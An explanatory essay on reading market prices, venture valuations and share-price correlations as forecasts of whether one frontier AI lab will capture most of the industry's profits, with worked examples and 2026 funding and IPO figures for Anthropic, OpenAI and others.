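# What financial market prices reveal about expected winner-take-all outcomes in AI

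## How a market price can be read as a forecast

A financial price is the amount investors pay today for a claim to future money, such as a share in a company's profits or the fixed repayments of a bond. That amount depends on what investors expect, so economists have long used prices to infer expectations, such as expected inflation from government bonds and the chance of a crash from options on shares. More recently, people have begun to read the prices of companies that build advanced AI in the same way. Investors have priced those companies in trillions of dollars. They may expect a winner-take-all outcome, in which one developer earns most of the profits made by AI developers and its rivals earn little, or a shared market, in which several developers each keep a substantial part.

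Market prices may contain information about which company will win in AI because investors, unlike commentators, can lose their whole stake if they pick the wrong one. Anyone who learns something about a lab's prospects before others do can also profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) starts from a similar premise, that if investors took the possibility of transformative AI seriously, they would act on it, and their actions would affect long-term prices, even those of assets with no direct link to AI. Transformative AI here means AI that greatly changes living standards, by accelerating growth or by endangering human survival.

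Some press articles read prices more loosely. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the AI company Anthropic joined the stock market, Pejic (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that the future of large language models now lay between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's shares had jumped, slumped and recovered, without the sustained rally that might have encouraged investors to buy into a more speculative company. Pejic reasoned that OpenAI, with much larger losses, would therefore struggle to sell its own shares at a good price, and would fall behind because money buys model quality. Although the conclusion is about how many companies will win, Pejic treats the share price as a cause, through its effect on a rival's access to capital, and does not extract a probability from it. Using the price as a forecast requires different reasoning, starting with a definition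 of winning.

### Three meanings of "winner"

"Winner-take-all" in AI most often means that one frontier lab takes most of the profits earned by all frontier labs. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The definition does not depend on the size of those profits, so a lab could win even if the total were small.

Other writers have in mind a contest between layers of the industry. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors to cloud companies, which rent computing power to labs, which train models and sell access to them. Suppose the whole chain earned $1 trillion a year in profit, with $700 billion going to chip designers, $250 billion to cloud companies and $50 billion to labs, and that one lab took $45 billion of the labs' share. That would be a winner-take-all outcome among labs, but chip designers would be the winners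 across the industry, and the leading lab's shareholders would have less than a twentieth of the total profit. Investors who foresaw exactly this would pay a fairly modest price for the winning lab. Some companies operate in several layers. Google, as Pejic points out, has its own chips, cloud and models, so its shares could do well whichever layer keeps the profit.

The third meaning is decisive capability, where one company builds an AI system so far ahead that no rival can catch up, perhaps because the system speeds up work on its successor. In the extreme version, governments cannot constrain the company either. Decisive capability and high profits don't always occur together. A government might take control of the system and leave shareholders with little. A lab might also take most of the industry's profits without a large technical lead, through cheaper computing or a larger customer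 base. Below, "the winner" means one lab among competing labs unless stated otherwise.

### From expectations to a price

A contract that pays $1 if a coin lands heads tomorrow would probably sell for about 50 cents, the payoff multiplied by its probability. Many prices differ from that product. Homeowners will pay more for fire insurance than the average payout plus the insurer's costs, because the money arrives when they have just lost a house and need it badly. Someone who read the probability of a fire straight off the premium would therefore overestimate it. Shares in ordinary companies tend to sell for less than their average payoff, because they pay well when the economy does well and their owners already have money.

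Economists capture this with the stochastic discount factor, the weight that investors put on a dollar in each possible future. The weight is high in futures where they expect to be poor and low where they expect to be rich. It also includes the ordinary preference for money sooner rather than later. With it, the price of anything that pays out at a future date is

P = E[M X]

where X is the payoff, M is the stochastic discount factor, and E is the average over all possible futures, each counted according to its real probability. Andrews and Farboodi set out this equation as a standard result. It follows from the absence of arbitrage, meaning that no trader can make a profit without either risk or outlay. An equivalent form is P = E[M] E[X] + Cov(M, X). The first term is the average payoff multiplied by the price of a certain dollar. The covariance in the second term is positive for an asset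 that pays when investors are poor, as insurance does, and negative for one that pays when they are rich.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a given lab wins and nothing otherwise, and it costs 30 cents. Ignoring interest, the price can be read as a 30 percent chance that the lab wins. Economists call this the risk-neutral probability. It combines the real chance of the event with how much investors value a dollar if the event happens, so it equals the real chance only if a dollar is worth the same to investors whether or not the lab wins.

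Suppose instead that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to investors when that lab wins. Write p for the real probability, and give M one value if the lab wins and another if it loses. The contract pays only when the lab wins, so its price of 0.30 equals p times the winning value of M. A certain dollar costs $1, so the average of M over both futures must be 1. The two conditions together give M = 1.35 if the lab wins, M = 0.90 if it loses, and p = 0.30 / 1.35, or about 22 percent. If a dollar is worth only half as much when the lab wins, the same steps give M = 0.65 and M = 1.30, and the real probability is about 46 percent. In general, for a risk-neutral probability q and a dollar worth k times as much if the lab wins,

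p = q / (q + k(1 − q)).

The same 30-cent price could reflect a chance of a little over one in five or of nearly one in two, and the price alone cannot show which is right. That depends on who the investors are and how the lab's victory would affect them. If the victory destroyed the value of everything else they owned, or cost them their jobs, k would exceed 1 and the price would overstate the lab's chances. If it came with a general boom, k would fall below 1 and the price would understate them.

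M can even be zero. The usual theory rules this out, because a claim that pays only in futures where M is zero would be free. Andrews and Farboodi argue that AI makes the exception worth considering. After human extinction nobody is left to value a payment, and in an economy so abundant that everyone can consume without limit, an extra dollar adds nothing. Suppose that the lab's real chance of winning is 40 percent, that half of those victories lead to one of these extremes, and that a dollar is worth the same in every other future. Out of 100 equally likely futures, money has a use in 80, and the lab wins in 20 of those. The contract will cost a quarter as much as a bond that pays $1 on the same date, so the apparent chance will be 25 percent. Andrews and Farboodi prove that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about futures in which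 M is above zero. Comparing the contract with the bond therefore can't reveal the 20 victories in which money has no use, however accurate investors' beliefs are. The problem is most serious for winning by decisive capability, because that kind of win is the most likely to lead to these extremes.

Shares are harder to interpret than this contract because X is an uncertain stream of profits over many years instead of a fixed $1. A rise in a lab's share price can come from higher expected profits, a change in M, or both. Andrews and Farboodi avoid this ambiguity by studying US government bonds, whose payments are fixed, so a change in price reflects only a change in M. Forecasts of AI's arrival based on interest rates rely on the same property. But bonds are less useful for studying which lab will win, because a government bond pays the same amount whichever lab comes out ahead. The division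 of the gains can affect its price only through M.

A change in price can be easier to interpret than its level, because an analyst can study the effect of a piece of news without explaining the whole price. If news about AI arrives on a known date, the change in price from shortly before to shortly after is approximately the change in investors' expectation of M times X. Other news arrives on the same days, so Andrews and Farboodi combine 30 dates rather than rely on one.

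### When the price may be a poor forecast

Even someone who knew the right value of M would need the price to contain good information. The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama put in its standard form in 1970, is that prices fully reflect the available information. If public facts showed that a lab's shares were too cheap, traders who noticed would buy them, raising the price until the shares were no longer underpriced. Versions of the hypothesis differ in what information they cover. The strongest includes private knowledge, such as what a lab's staff have seen of an unreleased model. Few economists accept that version, partly because the law restricts insiders from trading on what they know.

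The hypothesis requires only that nobody can use the available information to find pricing errors that run in a predictable direction. A contract at 30 cents will pay either a dollar or nothing, and both results are consistent with a fair price. Testing the hypothesis requires many similar bets, to see whether contracts at 30 cents pay out about three times in ten. It also requires a theory of M, because a lower payout rate could mean that the forecasts were bad or that investors value a dollar more in the outcomes where the contracts pay. The contest among frontier labs will probably happen only once, so its result will provide little evidence about whether the odds beforehand were sound.

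Pricing errors can persist, partly because it is hard to bet against an overpriced share. An investor who thinks a share is underpriced can buy it, but one who thinks it is overpriced and does not already own it has to sell short. This means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. The lender charges a fee and can ask for the shares back early. The possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising, so a short seller who is right about a company's eventual worth may run out of money first. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that the professionals who do most of this trading use other people's money, and that their clients tend to withdraw it after losses, which may be just when the mispricing is greatest.

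Sceptics usually can't short a private company because there are no shares to borrow, so its price is set by the investors keen enough to buy. Several rival labs could then have high prices at the same time even if every investor expects a single winner, because each lab's investors believe theirs will win. An outsider who read those prices as a forecast of a shared market would be attributing to investors a view that none of them holds.

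Contracts that pay far in the future are also harder to read as forecasts, partly because their prices are discounted for interest. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a certain dollar in ten years costs about 61 cents today, so a ten-year contract priced at 30 cents corresponds to a risk-neutral probability of about 49 percent, not 30. Traders also have little incentive to correct errors in these prices. A trader who knew that such a contract was a tenth too cheap would gain, on average, only about one percent a year extra by holding it to the end, while tying up the money for a decade and perhaps losing all of it. With AI, the winnings may also come too late to be useful. An investor who expects a catastrophe in 2035 has no reason to buy a contract that pays in 2036, and one who expects universal abundance has little reason to want the money. These incentive problems are smaller when opinion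 can shift before the contract pays, because the trader can then sell early at a profit, and greatest when only the outcome itself would change other traders' minds.

### Which labs have a market price

As of December 2026, investors can trade shares in some of the leading AI labs but not others. Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the four labs most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences. Three of the four now have a daily price in some form. Anthropic has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*,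 2026). Anthropic's shares come closest to a price for a frontier lab alone, because Alphabet's shares are also a claim on its advertising business and SpaceX's on its rockets and satellites. OpenAI is still private, although it had taken the first formal step towards a listing by June (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). Some Chinese labs are listed too. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, and both rose by more than 18 percent during the day on 27 November, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%*, 2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, are still private. DeepSeek has completed a $15 billion funding round and may list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to TechNode (*DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026). Moonshot is valued at $50 billion and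 plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Euronews (*Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, 2026).

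## Why a company's value cannot by itself distinguish one winner from several

Shareholders receive more when a lab earns more, so the price of a share depends on the lab's average payoff over all possible futures. A 50 percent chance of all the profits has the same average as a certain half of them. Two labs with equal valuations could therefore be in a market where only one will survive, or in one where both will share the profits. This problem matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because their valuations are close. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, puts OpenAI at $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round and Anthropic at $965 billion after its round in May.

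### An example with two labs

Suppose only two labs, A and B, sell advanced AI, and their future profits will add up to a prize of either $2 trillion or $4 trillion, with equal probability. If we ignore interest and assume a dollar is worth the same to investors in every future, an asset's price is its average payoff.

In a simple example, labs A and B compete for a prize that is equally likely to be worth $2 trillion or $4 trillion. If one lab takes the whole prize and each is equally likely to win, A has a 50% chance of getting nothing, a 25% chance of $2 trillion and a 25% chance of $4 trillion, which averages $1.5 trillion. If the labs split the prize equally, A gets $1 trillion or $2 trillion with equal probability, which also averages $1.5 trillion. The same is true of B, so someone who saw only the two valuations could not tell which case investors had in mind.

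The labs' combined value doesn't distinguish one winner from several either. An investor who owned both labs would collect the whole prize whether one lab won it or the two shared it, and would pay $3 trillion in either case. Some investors hold a smaller version of this position. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that many people in the industry are betting on several labs winning, and cites an investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who owns the same fraction of every contender is betting on the size of AI's total profits and doesn't need to predict how the labs will divide them.

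### Expected share and probability of winning

Dividing A's value by the combined value gives one half. This is A's expected share of the prize, which equals A's chance of winning only if the loser gets nothing.

The same distinction exists among prediction-market contracts, which pay according to future events. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) compares a contract that pays $1 if Al Gore wins the popular vote with one that pays $1 for every percentage point of the vote he receives. The first contract's price gives the probability that he wins, while the second's gives his average expected vote share. If the vote-share contract cost $50, traders might be certain of a tie, or they might think 40 and 60 percent equally likely. A share in a lab resembles the vote-share contract because its price also reflects an average over possible outcomes.

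Valuations are more informative when they are lopsided. If A were worth $2.7 trillion and B $0.3 trillion, and the division of the prize did not depend on its size, A's expected share would be 90 percent. If p is the probability that A takes at least 80 percent of the prize, its expected share can't exceed p + 0.8(1 − p), because A gets at most the whole prize when it reaches that threshold and less than 80 percent when it doesn't. For the expected share to be 90 percent, p must be at least one half. When the two labs are worth the same, their valuations set no such minimum, and the chance that one of them takes at least 80 percent could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

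### Three prices that do differ

The labs' average payoffs are the same in both cases, but the spread of the payoffs and the relation between one lab's payoff and another's are different. Three quantities measure these differences.

One measure that differs between the two cases is the correlation between A's and B's payoffs, which is +1 if they always rise and fall in step and −1 if they always move in exact opposition. In the shared case A and B receive identical amounts, so the correlation is +1. In the winner-take-all case one of them always receives nothing, so the product of their payoffs is always zero. The covariance is the average of that product minus the product of the two averages, or 0 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25. The variance of each lab's payoff is its average square minus the square of its average, or 5 − 2.25 = 2.75. Dividing −2.25 by 2.75 gives a correlation of about −0.82. It is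 not −1 because the size of the prize is also uncertain, and a larger prize raises both labs' expected payoffs.

The next is a call option, the right to buy something later at a price agreed now. An option to buy all of A for $2 trillion once the outcome is known is worth $0.5 trillion in the winner-take-all case, because its owner gains $2 trillion in the quarter of futures where A wins the larger prize and doesn't use it otherwise. The option is worthless in the shared case, where A never receives more than $2 trillion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a related contract, which pays the square of an outcome. Its price, together with that of an ordinary contract on the same outcome, shows how widely traders think the result could vary. On lab A, the squared contract would cost twice as much in the winner-take-all case as in the shared one.

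Debt, by contrast, is worth less in the winner-take-all case. Suppose A owes $0.5 trillion. In the shared case it always earns enough to repay, so the debt is worth the full amount. In the winner-take-all case A can repay only if it wins, so the debt is worth $0.25 trillion. The whole company, shares and debt together, is worth $1.5 trillion in both cases, which leaves $1 trillion for shareholders in the shared case and $1.25 trillion in the winner-take-all case. Shares are worth more in the winner-take-all case because lenders bear part of the loss if A fails. The two cases therefore give the same value for the whole company, but a heavily indebted lab's share price would differ between them.

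### When investors are unsure which case they are in

Real investors would assign some probability to each case. Let w be the probability of the winner-take-all case. Each lab is still worth $1.5 trillion, whatever w is. In trillions of dollars, the option is worth 0.5w and the debt is worth 0.5 − 0.25w. The correlation is

(1 − 10w) / (1 + 10w).

The correlation is +0.33 when w is 5 percent and zero when w is 10 percent. Above that it is negative, at −0.5 for a w of 30 percent, −0.67 for 50 percent and −0.82 for 100 percent. Because most of the change happens at low values of w, a correlation would be good at showing whether investors took the winner-take-all case seriously at all, but poor at distinguishing a w of 50 percent from one of 90 percent.

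The 10 percent threshold depends on the prize in the example. In general, the correlation turns negative when w exceeds the variance of the prize divided by the average of its square, which is 1/10 here. If the prize were either $1 trillion or $5 trillion, with the same average of $3 trillion, the threshold would be 4/13, or about 31 percent. The less investors know about how large AI's profits will be, the more the labs' values move together, and the easier it is to miss a real expectation of a single winner.

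A winner may also take only part of the industry's value. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier labs racing towards more capable AI. If no catastrophe intervenes, every lab keeps a business of some value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Gan sets the prize at half of the industry's final value, so the winner ends up with two thirds of the total and each loser with one sixth. In this model, a lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, but its expected share of the industry's value is about 44 percent.

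Gan had to assume the size of the prize, for a reason similar to the problem with valuations. The model is set to match an assumed racing speed, with labs putting half of their computing power into research. That speed depends only on the size of the prize multiplied by how much a head start improves a lab's odds. A prize of 75 percent of the industry's value, with a head start improving a lab's odds by a third less, would produce the same race. Observing how hard labs compete therefore would not show how much of the market the winner will keep.

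If the prize is half of the total, whichever of labs A and B wins gets three quarters and the other gets one quarter. The table compares this market with the others. In the even-chance column, w is 50 percent.

| Quantity (money in $ trillion) | One lab takes all | Equal halves | Even chance of either | Winner takes three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Value of A and B together | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
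| Correlation of A and B | −0.82 | +1 | −0.67 | −0.43 |
| Option to buy A at 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Debt of 0.5 owed by A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The option has the same price in the last two columns, so an analyst who saw only that price could not tell an even chance of total victory from the certainty of a partial one. The debt's price does differ, because a loser that keeps a quarter of even the smaller prize has just enough to repay, whereas a loser that keeps nothing defaults.

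### What the results assume

The example assumes the prize is the same size in both cases. But a monopolist may earn more than two competitors combined, because competitors cut prices to win each other's customers. Suppose competition reduced combined profits by a third in the shared case. Each lab would then be worth $1 trillion if investors were certain of that case, and its value would rise by $50 billion for each ten-point increase in w. The valuation would now depend on how the gains were divided, but an observer still could not infer w from it. A value of $1.25 trillion could mean that w was 50 percent, or that investors were certain of a shared market and expected the underlying prize to be a quarter larger. News that made a single winner more likely would also raise both labs' values on the same day, and most people would interpret that as good news about AI in general.

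Other effects work in the opposite direction. Axios reports a worry that a dominant lab would leave government customers unable to shop around and would slow AI's spread through the economy, which would make the prize smaller. Racing can also use up part of the prize. Meng's *A Patent Race in a Real Options Setting* models two start-ups competing for one patent, with nothing for the loser. Each start-up's expected remaining cost rises or falls unpredictably as it invests. At worst, the racing firms' combined value was more than 35 percent lower than it would have been under joint control, because the firm that was behind kept spending for fear of losing. The loss exceeded 2 percent only when the firms were nearly level. Leading AI labs may well be nearly level, but Meng's figure is for one patent and chosen parameters, so it is better evidence that the effect can be large than of its size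 in AI.

The example also assumes that the size of the prize is unrelated to how it is divided. The two may be linked, for instance if a system powerful enough to earn $4 trillion is also powerful enough to shut out rivals. Suppose one lab takes everything when the prize is large and the labs share when it is small. The overall chance of a single winner is 50 percent, yet the option is worth $0.5 trillion, the same as if a single winner were certain. If instead the labs share the large prize and one lab takes the small one, the option is worth nothing, the same as if a shared market were certain. In both cases each lab is still worth $1.5 trillion, and the debt is worth $0.375 trillion, the correct price for a w of 50 percent. The option's price implies the wrong probability because the option pays only when the prize is large.

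The correlation depends most on timing. The correlation of −0.82 is between final payoffs, after everyone knows who won. Over a month or a year, the labs' prices respond only to the news that arrives in that time. If investors learned tomorrow only that the prize would be $4 trillion, A and B would both rise to $2 trillion in either case. If they learned only that A's chance of winning had risen to 60 percent, A would go to $1.8 trillion and B to $1.2 trillion. A 10 percent change in the expected prize and a five-point change in A's chance of winning each move A by about $150 billion. If each period brought one change of each kind, up or down at random, the correlation between the labs' price changes would be about zero, even if investors were certain that only one lab would win.

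In Meng's model, only one firm can ever win, yet the two firms' returns have a correlation of +1 when neither invests, because the only news is about the patent's value. When both invest, their progress and setbacks change each firm's odds of winning, and the correlation can fall to −0.7. A positive correlation between labs is therefore weak evidence against a winner-take-all outcome, particularly in a quiet period. Interest rates and general market sentiment also move shares together, and a third lab or a cheap open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) could damage both A and B. A negative correlation would be harder to attribute to other causes, and one place to look for it is in rivals' share prices around model releases.

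Some evidence from ordinary industries supports treating the correlation between companies' returns as a sign of market structure. *Strategic Investment and Industry Risk Dynamics* (Bustamante, 2015) finds, both in a model and in data, that returns correlate more positively in less concentrated industries. But that finding concerns how industries were already organised, whereas investors in AI labs are guessing how a market will end up.

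### Leaders, laggards and market risk

Labs A and B were evenly matched, but when one lab is ahead, the race also affects how risky each lab is, and so how much investors will pay for the same expected payoff. The usual measure of this risk is beta, how far a company's shares tend to move when the whole stock market moves. Shares with a beta of 2 tend to fall by 20 percent when the market falls by 10 percent. Investors can protect themselves from one company's bad luck by spreading their money across many, but they can't escape this systematic risk, so they demand a higher average return for bearing it.

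Among US public companies, a small set of large firms does most of the innovating, and these leaders have considerably lower systematic risk than the laggards. To explain this, *Corporate Innovation and Returns* (Bena and Garlappi, 2020) models a patent race that only one firm can win. Andrew Ellul, the editor who handled the paper, summarizes the mechanism in a *Paper Spotlight* for the Society for Financial Studies. Firms can't recover money once they have invested it, and major breakthroughs depend on each firm's own luck. Part of a laggard's value is the option to invest in innovation later. When the leader invests, that option loses value and the laggard becomes riskier. In the model, a firm's expected return falls with its own innovation and rises with its rivals'.

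Meng's formula helps show why falling behind can raise a firm's beta. A firm's beta equals the patent's beta times the percentage change in the firm's value when the patent's value changes by 1 percent. Suppose a leading lab can expect $2 trillion of the prize on average, a trailing lab can expect $1 trillion, and each must still spend $0.5 trillion, so they are worth $1.5 trillion and $0.5 trillion. If the prize grows by 10 percent, the leading lab's value rises 13 percent to $1.7 trillion, and the trailing lab's rises 20 percent to $0.6 trillion. The trailing lab gains more in percentage terms because the same remaining costs take up a larger share of its expected payoff.

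Bena and Garlappi tested their predictions on company patents from 1950 to 2010, sorted by field of technology, and found strong support. Companies with a larger share of the innovation had lower betas. Ellul points out that analysts who estimate a company's cost of capital from the betas of its industry peers may therefore go wrong. Someone who valued a trailing AI lab using the beta of a leading one would discount its future profits at too low a rate and overestimate its value.

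Competition may raise the return that investors require. *Risk Premia and Preemption in R&D Ventures* (Garlappi, 2004), an earlier model of a patent race with several stages, found that competition could add up to five percentage points a year compared with firms that collude. If investors required 15 percent a year instead of 10, they would pay about 36 percent less for a payoff ten years away. Racing labs could therefore be worth much less than colluding ones even if their expected profits were identical. But an observer would already need to know the expected profits to detect this in a valuation.

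Betas are plausible but ambiguous evidence of whether investors expect a single winner in AI. The patent data show the pattern that a winner-take-all race predicts, but a trailing company in a shared market can also have a high beta if its remaining costs are large relative to its value. The arithmetic above would work equally well for two labs certain of a two-thirds share and a one-third share. In Meng's model, a firm's beta rises as it falls behind, then drops once it is so far back that it stops investing, because its value then depends mostly on whether the leader stumbles. A lab with a low beta could therefore be close to winning or have nearly lost. Patents are also a less natural measure for AI labs, which can keep their methods secret, and Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, too short a time to estimate beta reliably.

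## Private funding rounds and Anthropic's stock market listing

Until Anthropic went public in November 2026, nearly all prices for it and OpenAI came from private funding rounds, in which a few investors negotiate with the company over new shares. These rounds produce a new price only every few months, and the valuation newspapers report usually exceeds what the company is worth.

### How a round produces a headline value

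The headline figure for a private funding round is the post-money valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by all the company's shares. The share count includes options that staff have not exercised and options that the company has set aside but not granted. The payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 in October 2014 and had 388 million shares counted this way, so the press valued it at $6 billion. Thirteen months later, Square listed on the stock market at $9 a share.

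New investors pay a high price partly because they receive a better kind of share. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which they can exchange for common shares, the kind founders and staff hold, if the company does well. If the company closes or sells for a low price, they can claim their money back before common shareholders get anything. Square had also promised its 2014 investors at least $18.56 a share in a stock market listing, so it had to give them another $93 million in shares when it listed at $9.

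Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares that convert into a tenth of a company, and a buyer will later pay either $1.6 billion or $40 million for the whole company, with equal probability. At the high price, the investor converts and receives $160 million. At the low price, the investor takes all $40 million, because preferred shareholders get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. The investor receives $100 million on average, so the price was fair. The post-money valuation is $1 billion, but the company is worth only $820 million on average, and each older share is worth 80% of what the new investor paid per share.

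The finance professors Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, ran this reasoning backwards for real companies. They took the rights of each class of share from legal filings and assumed that a company's value follows a random path, with a volatility of 90 percent a year, until a sale, a listing or a closure. They then looked for the starting value that makes the new investors' deal fair:

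I = E[e^(−rT) f(X(T))]

Here I is the money invested, T is the uncertain date on which the investors get paid, X(T) is the company's value on that date, and r is the risk-free interest rate. The function f turns the company's value into the investors' payout, and the average uses risk-neutral probabilities. Under plain investment terms, a company with a headline value of $1 billion was worth $771 million, so the headline was 30 percent too high. Promising the new investors twice their money back, instead of once, raised the overstatement to 94 percent.

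In the version published in 2020, Gornall and Strebulaev found that the reported valuations of 135 US unicorns, private companies reportedly worth more than $1 billion, averaged 48 percent above fair value. Fourteen were more than double fair value. A reported valuation can also rise while fair value falls. In August 2008, SpaceX raised its post-money valuation 36 percent by promising new investors double their money back, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67 percent.

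Anthropic's May 2026 round had plain terms. The share-trading platform Forge Global lists a price of $589.01 for preferred shares with a single refund right and one-for-one conversion to common shares. Outside investors had put in about $118 billion in total, or 12 percent of the $965 billion headline valuation, close to the 15 percent in Gornall and Strebulaev's plain example. If the headline valuation overstated Anthropic's value by 30 percent, as in that example, the company was worth about $740 billion. That estimate is probably too low, because a refund right adds little to a share's price if it will soon lapse. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares in a successful listing, and Anthropic filed to go public only days after the round.

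The size of the overstatement also depends on how badly a losing lab would do. In the example above, if the low sale brought in nothing, the refund would be worthless and the $1 billion headline valuation would be correct. If it brought in $100 million, enough for a full refund, the same valuation would be 82 percent too high. Correcting a valuation therefore requires already knowing whether the losers in AI will keep anything, which is what someone might be trying to learn from it.

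### Suppliers as investors, and thin trading

Peterson points out that some investors in AI labs also sell them computing power. These investors can profit from both their stakes and their sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion, the lab spends it all on the chip maker's products, and half of those sales are profit. If the lab would not have bought the chips otherwise, the chip maker breaks even if its stake is worth only $5 billion.

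Some of Anthropic's chip and cloud suppliers are also major investors in the company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic and had committed in April to invest up to $40 billion more, with $30 billion of that dependent on milestones. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. But Forge Global's list of investors in the May round also includes Fidelity, Baillie Gifford and Sequoia, which don't sell chips or cloud services. They accepted the same price, so the suppliers' side benefits can't explain all of it, although Anthropic might have had to accept a lower price to sell as many shares without the suppliers.

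Between rounds, staff and early investors sometimes sell shares on platforms such as Forge. These secondary markets could in principle correct a stale price, but trading is thin and the shares for sale often differ from those sold in funding rounds. Gornall and Strebulaev describe a platform that advertised common shares in the shopping company Wish at a 20.6 percent discount to what recent investors had paid, without making clear that those investors held preferred shares. A sale of Wish for $750 million would have repaid the preferred investors and left the common shares with nothing. For Anthropic, *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*, a guide by the crypto exchange BitMEX, put the value implied by Forge's prices between $380 billion and $965 billion, depending on which round served as the basis. Those figures are the headline values of the February and May rounds, so the range adds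 little information.

### OpenAI's lead and its reversal

OpenAI's headline value was $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose faster, from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The table shows each lab's most recent figure at six dates. Most of the figures come from Peterson.

| Date | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI divided by Anthropic |
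|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 300 (from March) | 183 | 1.64 |
| February 2026 | 730 (before new money) | 380 | 1.92 |
| March 2026 | 852 | 380 (from February) | 2.24 |
| May 2026 | 852 (from March) | 965 | 0.88 |
| October 2026 | 1,430 (sought) | 965 (from May) | 1.48 |
| November 2026 | 1,250 | 1,490 (at listing) | 0.84 |

The ratio is least reliable when one of the prices is old. The figure for September 2025 probably understates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI's price was six months old. OpenAI's apparent return to the lead in October 2026 came only from comparing the price it hoped to get with the price Anthropic had got in the spring.

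Differences in share terms could also distort the ratio. If one lab's headline valuation were 30 percent too high and the other's 10 percent too high, correcting both would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.2. That would make it unclear which lab was worth more in May, but it is far too little to explain the ratio's fall from 2.24 to 0.88, a factor of about 2.5.

The reversal counts against the idea that investors saw an early lead in AI as permanent. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that the company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the early lead. If investors had thought this head start locked in ChatGPT's customers, a few months of good sales at Anthropic should not have been enough to put it ahead.

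If the two valuations measured each lab's expected share of a joint prize, OpenAI's share would have fallen from 69 percent in March to 47 percent in May. A forecast that makes good use of information can't keep moving that fast for long. If p is the current expected share, the squared changes in the forecast between now and the final outcome should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), the largest possible variance of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and averages p. When p is 0.69, the limit is about 0.21, and a single fall of 22 points contributes 0.05, almost a quarter of it. So either investors were quickly becoming more certain about who would win, or the prices were responding to something other than the final division of the prize.

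Higher current sales are the most likely explanation for the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Between February and May, its valuation rose by a factor of 2.5, while its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to more than $47 billion, a factor of at least 3.4. Investors therefore paid about $27 per dollar of sales in February and at most $20.5 in May. They had paid about $35 per dollar of OpenAI's sales in March. Investors who believed that Anthropic had now secured the market would probably have paid more per dollar of its sales. The comparison is rough, since the price per dollar of sales tends to fall as companies grow and Peterson warns that the two labs may count sales through cloud companies differently.

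Axios reported in April 2026 that corporate IT teams were also avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch when the leading model changed, which happened every few months. All this is evidence against lock-in so far, but it is much weaker evidence about whether there will eventually be a single winner, because the lead can change several times before one lab wins.

### Venture money in two labs

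OpenAI and Anthropic announced $217 billion of funding between February and May 2026, although Anthropic's investors had already promised $15 billion of that. By March 2026, OpenAI alone had a higher headline value than the combined reported value of the world's unicorns in mid-2017, which Gornall and Strebulaev put at a little over $700 billion across more than 200 companies.

Concentration on this scale suggests that investors expect few labs to matter, but it does not show that they expect only one to. Training advanced models is expensive, so labs would need very large rounds even if five of them were going to share the market. The size of a round reflects what a lab intends to spend as well as what its investors expect it to earn.

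SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI, but other large funds have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Forge lists the investment firm Altimeter among the investors in Anthropic's May round, and Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, is an investor in OpenAI. The investment firm Coatue joined the same round and is a long-standing OpenAI shareholder. These holdings are consistent with Axios's report that investors are betting on several winners.

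But an investor who expects one winner and can't tell which lab it will be also has reason to hold both, since their combined payoff is the same however it is divided between them. The holdings therefore don't show which outcome these investors expect. Their stated opinions are more direct evidence, but people with money in several labs have an incentive to say that several will succeed.

The funds with stakes in both labs may also make the ratio of the two prices a less reliable signal. A fund that owns the labs in proportion to their values loses nothing if investors overrate one and underrate the other by the same amount. The mistake matters to the fund only when it decides where to invest new money.

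### Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78. It also increased the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. After the banks used their right to buy more, the sale came to 1.127 billion shares and raised $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed two days later. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

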